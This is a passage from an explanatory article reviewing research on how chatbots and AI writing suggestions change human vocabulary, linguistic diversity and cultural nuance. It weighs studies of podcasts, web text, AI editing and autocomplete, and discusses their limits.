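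In science and technology podcasts, 28 of the 36 highest-scoring words were used more often than estimated, 13 of them clearly so. At its peak, the typical word in this group was about 50 percent above its estimate. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed at their higher levels. The timing also points to ChatGPT, because the researchers found no such rise when they ran the same analysis as if ChatGPT had been released in any of 28 earlier months.

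This is good evidence that ChatGPT changed how some people speak, though it doesn't show how. A podcast host who says "delve" may use ChatGPT, may read articles that other people edited with it, or may have picked up the word from a guest. The evidence also doesn't show that speech has become less varied. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer, so speakers may have added words to their vocabulary without dropping any.

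### Keeping a chatbot's words after the conversation

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment with 496 people to test whether talking to a chatbot is enough to change the words someone uses. Each person played 12 rounds of a game in which a chatbot described one of six pictures and the person had to pick it out. The researchers had secretly told the chatbot which of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", to use with each player, choosing at random. After each round, the player described the picture aloud.

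The players then spent three minutes on unrelated arithmetic and pattern puzzles. Finally, with no chatbot present, they described new pictures of the same kinds of things.

| | Used a word after the chatbot had used it | Used a word after the chatbot had used its synonym |
|---|---|---|
| During the game | 61% | 17% |
| With new pictures, after the puzzles | 58% | 23% |

When asked directly which of two words they preferred, people chose the chatbot's word 63 percent of the time. Only 15 of the 496 people had noticed a pattern in the chatbot's vocabulary.

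Because the researchers assigned the words at random, the chatbot must have caused the difference. People also kept using the words after the chatbot had gone, so the effect goes beyond convergence within one conversation. But they kept them for only a few minutes, while describing pictures for an imagined future player of the same game, when it is sensible to reuse a word that has just worked. To show a lasting habit, the researchers would have to record the same people days later, talking about something else.

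Yakura and colleagues report that the effect was about as large as those earlier studies found between people. Chatbots may therefore be no better than a friend at passing on words. The main difference is that a chatbot talks to many more people.

### Whether writing has become less varied

The largest study of linguistic variety, *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), measured five features in each of more than 880,000 texts. It appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Four of the features concern vocabulary: the share of distinct words, the number of words used only once, how unpredictable the word choice is, and the chance that two words picked at random are the same. The fifth is the average distance between grammatically linked words, which tends to be greater in complicated sentences.

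The researchers then calculated the variance of these features each month, which measures how much texts differ from each other. Variance can fall even as the average text becomes richer. Suppose the share of distinct words is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three stories one month, and 0.55, 0.6 and 0.65 in three stories a year later. The average has risen from 0.5 to 0.6, but the variance has fallen by three-quarters. In the real data, the average level of the features also rose as the variance fell.

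Sourati and colleagues tracked stories on Reddit, local news articles on the website Patch, and abstracts of computer science papers. Variance declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling in the abstracts, but it fell faster after the release.

They also used a detector to estimate the share of each month's text that came from AI, and tested whether that share helped predict later changes in variance. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories, but not for the news articles. This kind of test shows that one change tends to come before another, but not that the first causes the second. The Reddit result is also fragile, because the test fits about 40 parameters to about 60 months of usable data.

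Even if AI did cause the decline, people's own writing may not have changed. The collections mix AI-written, AI-edited and unaided text, and the study doesn't separate text that people and AI wrote together. In Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026), Morteza Dehghani, who oversaw the study, says that even people who don't use AI have begun to write more like it. The news articles come closest to supporting this, because their variance fell without following the share of AI text. Sourati and colleagues suggest that journalists may be imitating AI prose they have read, but undetected AI editing would produce the same pattern.

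### What AI editing removes

The evidence about edited text is much firmer. Sourati and colleagues took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts written before ChatGPT and gave GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro simple requests to polish them, such as to rephrase the text or correct its grammar. The variance of an overall complexity score typically fell by 21 to 50 percent. There were exceptions, such as a rise from 0.0090 to 0.0111 when Llama corrected the grammar of the abstracts. The meaning stayed much the same, with 87 percent of rewrites scoring above 0.95 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical.

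AI editing also made it harder to infer a writer's personal traits. The researchers trained programs to guess these traits from people's original texts, which included student essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress. They then gave the programs AI-edited versions of the same texts. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and fall when a program misses people with a trait or assigns it to people without it.

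| Trait | Original text | AI-edited text | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Gender | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Political party | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Personality | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Empathy | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| Moral values | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

This is partly because editing weakened some of the patterns that connect words to traits. In the original speeches, for example, women used more words for negative emotions than men, but this difference largely disappeared after editing. Other patterns survived, such as the link between these words and neuroticism.

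The study probably overstates some of these losses. It counts the link between pronouns and extraversion as lost because the correlation was no longer statistically significant, but it had fallen only from 0.064 to 0.055. The programs had also trained only on unedited text, and might have done better if they had trained on edited text too.

When they were wrong, they more often took the writers of edited texts to be older, male and Democrats. If human readers make similar mistakes, editing could both hide what someone is like and give a false impression of them. Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that hiding it has advantages, because people can use clues in someone's writing for surveillance or discrimination. A job applicant may be glad if an employer can't guess their age, but a patient may not want software to remove signs of depression from a message to a doctor.

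### AI wording on the web

People now read a lot of AI-written prose even if they never use a chatbot. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, examined 490,000 English-language web pages for the Pew Research Center. In July 2026, 10 percent of a random sample of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, more than a third did. Early in 2026, the share was about 9 percent on .com addresses and about 1 percent on .edu and .gov addresses.

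The detector makes mistakes, and had flagged about 1 percent of .com pages from 2021, before ChatGPT existed. That error rate is too low to explain the increase. Pew also counted features that AI uses more than people do, in pages published since ChatGPT's release:

| Uses per 10,000 words | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Commas before "and" or "or" in a list | 34.0 | 46.3 | 55.5 |
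| Words that AI favours | 11.9 | 25.7 | 26.0 |
| Phrases like "it's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

AI-written pages could account for all of this increase. Suppose AI writes a third of new pages, all pages are equally long, and people use em dashes as often as they did in early 2023. The average would still reach 11.2 if AI-written pages contained about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words, roughly four times the rate on pages written by people. Pew's figures therefore show how much AI wording people encounter online, but not whether they have started to use it themselves.

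### How suggestions make the expected words easier

Many people encounter AI wording as they write, in suggestions that finish their sentences. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, tested how such suggestions affect writing by 60 Indian and 58 American participants. Each participant wrote about a favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for leave. Some wrote without AI, while others saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o in grey text and could accept one by pressing the tab key.

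Without AI suggestions, the Indian and American essays had an average similarity in meaning of 0.48, on a scale where 1 is identical. With suggestions, it rose to 0.54. A program that guessed whether the writer was Indian or American correctly classified 90.6 percent of the essays written without suggestions and 83.5 percent of those written with them. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9 to 60 percent, even though they didn't mention festivals or foods that could reveal the writer's nationality. Grammar corrections don't seem to explain the change, since suggestions didn't significantly reduce errors in the Indian essays.

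AI suggestions made Indians' writing 0.22 standard deviations more like that of unaided Americans, and Americans' writing 0.12 standard deviations more like that of unaided Indians. Some of the change was in what people wrote about their own culture. One person writing without suggestions described Diwali, the Hindu festival of lights, as a time when the family worships the goddess Lakshmi, while an essay written with suggestions mentioned lights, sweets, gifts and "joyous celebrations".

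Suggestions can have this effect without persuading anyone that the suggested words are better. A language model offers a likely continuation, and the writer can accept it with one keystroke. Suppose someone is typing a sentence about why they love biryani, and the software offers "rich flavors and spices". Writing "nutmeg and date chutney" instead takes 23 keystrokes and the effort of ignoring the grey text. A writer with only a slight preference for the nutmeg may not bother. Each choice is trivial, but thousands of writers with different preferences will accept similar phrases.

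The effort also depends on who is writing. The first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. None of the Indian writers chose the first public figure it suggested. The suggestions became more Indian as people typed more, so writers with unexpected tastes could still get help, but they had to type more first. This is a mild form of conformity pressure, since writers can always ignore the suggestions.

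A developer could easily miss the problem, because Indian writers accepted 25 percent of the suggestions in a typical task and Americans only 19 percent, which makes the tool look better suited to Indians. But Indians also edited suggestions in slightly more of their tasks and gained less speed from each one they accepted. People still have a good reason to use the suggestions, since Indians finished 35 percent faster with them and Americans 30 percent faster.

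The study was small, and the evidence that suggestions changed people's choices is weak. Three of the Indian writers' essays named sushi as a favourite food when written with suggestions, and none did when written without them, while the share who chose Christmas barely changed. On average, 53 percent of the text in the Indian writers' assisted essays came from the AI. The experiment therefore shows how people's writing changes while they use AI, but not whether they write differently once the suggestions stop.

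Agarwal and colleagues review earlier research on predictive text, which found that single-word suggestions help people type faster but don't give them ideas, whereas longer phrases can give them ideas but also distract them. They also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved towards its views. That is more serious than borrowing a phrase, because the person may then judge later drafts by the new opinion.

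A tool could reduce the pressure by offering suggestions only after the writer has named the food or festival. This would save less typing, but the writer would make the most important choice without seeing a suggestion.

### Whether people carry their chatbot manner into other conversations

People could also pick up habits from the way they have to write to machines. The business researcher Selcen Ozturkcan and colleagues call this "robotoid humanness" in a 2026 paper in *AI & Society*. In the University of Birmingham's *Interacting with customer service AI can make people act more like robots*, they describe a cycle in which a customer acts, a robot responds, and the customer internalises the exchange after many repetitions. ScienceAlert summarises the result as people becoming more "AI-compatible" by limiting their quirks and unpredictability.

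IBM's *Are you starting to sound like the chatbots you talk to?* (2026) gives the example of a customer asking a bot for a refund. The bot can't handle an unusual problem, so the customer drops the courtesies and background and writes in short, clear sentences. After getting the refund, the customer is more likely to write that way again, and may eventually do so without thinking, even to people.

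The paper reports no experiment, as IBM points out, but it offers propositions for others to test. It also combines two explanations, reward (as in the refund example) and mirroring (the tendency to imitate whoever one is talking to), which can predict opposite results. If a cheerful, chatty bot rewarded customers for being brief, mirroring would make them more cheerful and chatty, while reward would make them terser.

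Existing evidence slightly favours reward. Zhang and Yu found that customers write less politely to a chatbot than to human agents, while Derner and colleagues found that users of a friendly chatbot did not adopt its warmth. But neither study followed people into later conversations. Zhang and Yu's finding could even count against the theory, since it suggests that people can keep separate styles for machines and humans.

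An experiment could test whether reward forms a habit by randomly giving customers one of two bots that are equally chatty and equally generous with refunds. One would understand ordinary messages, and the other would respond only to short, simple ones. Researchers would compare how the customers wrote to friends or colleagues in the weeks before, during and after they used the bot. If reward does form a habit, those who used the limited bot should become terser with people too, and stay that way after they stop using it. If both groups became chattier, mirroring would be the better explanation. If customers changed only how they wrote to the bot, they would have learned a separate style for it.

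For now, there are only anecdotes about such habits. In Tech Times UK's *Tech Investor Says AI Is Affecting How She Talks* (2026), the AI consultant Allie K. Miller recalls start-up founders saying that their terse "cave man speak" had spread from prompts to everyday life, in remarks such as "Why no bullets?" Miller also describes colleagues interrupting someone who rambles to ask what the goal is, partly to help the AI taking notes, so they are adapting to a machine while talking to each other. These are heavy users who work in technology, and people interrupted rambling colleagues before chatbots existed.

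### Comparison with earlier media

One reply is that language has always changed with its media, including printing, broadcasting and the internet, and that a podcast host saying "meticulous" harms nobody. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) is mostly a warning, but it accepts that too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that some standardisation may help. AI editing can also help people who write in a second language and would otherwise face prejudice.

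This is a good reply to people who object to change as such, but it is less convincing about where the change comes from. New media usually bring new words because there are new things to name. Yakura and colleagues also found this in the podcasts they studied, where "vaccine" became more common during the pandemic and "prompt" after 2022. But "delve" doesn't name anything new. It spread because a few companies' models happened to use it often and millions of people were using those models. Yakura and colleagues compare this with early broadcasting, when many people also listened to a few sources. Unlike radio announcers, though, language models also finish people's sentences and rewrite their letters.

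The reply also doesn't help someone whose way of writing becomes harder to use. The Indian writers could still describe Diwali in their own way, but the tool made a more generic description quicker to write. The loss is small, and writers can avoid it by turning the suggestions off if they notice it. They may not think to look, because Chrome and Edge switch on this kind of feature by default, according to Agarwal and colleagues.

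### Writers who avoid sounding like AI

Another reply is that people will correct the problem themselves once they recognise AI's style. The use of "delve" in podcasts gives this some support. It peaked around mid-2024, as people began to discuss the word as a sign of AI writing, and then fell below the level expected without ChatGPT.

Newer models explain part of the fall in the use of "delve". When GPT-3.5 edited abstracts, it raised the odds of the word appearing about 380-fold. GPT-4o raised them about 40-fold, and GPT-5 reduced them to 70% of their original level. But speakers' use of the word fell below normal, which suggests that some now avoid it, though the estimates for the latest months are uncertain. If people had only stopped hearing the word from chatbots, its use should have returned to normal.

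People can avoid chatbot language only if they notice it. "Delve" became famous as a chatbot word, but "boast" and "showcase" did not, and podcast speakers still use those two more than expected. In the picture game, hardly anyone noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so few could have decided to resist it. Avoiding the best-known AI words may do little to prevent people from picking up less obvious patterns, such as sentence structure.

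People also adapt to AI by avoiding its style, which takes effort. Will Barnett, a recruiter quoted in Tech Times UK, now edits messages he wrote himself so that they sound less like a chatbot's. Yakura and colleagues warn that people who use AI to write in a second language could also suffer, because readers may come to associate the words chatbots use most with a lack of skill. Readers can't tell whether a person or a chatbot chose a word, so someone who has used em dashes for thirty years may now have to give them up or put up with people assuming that a chatbot wrote their letters.
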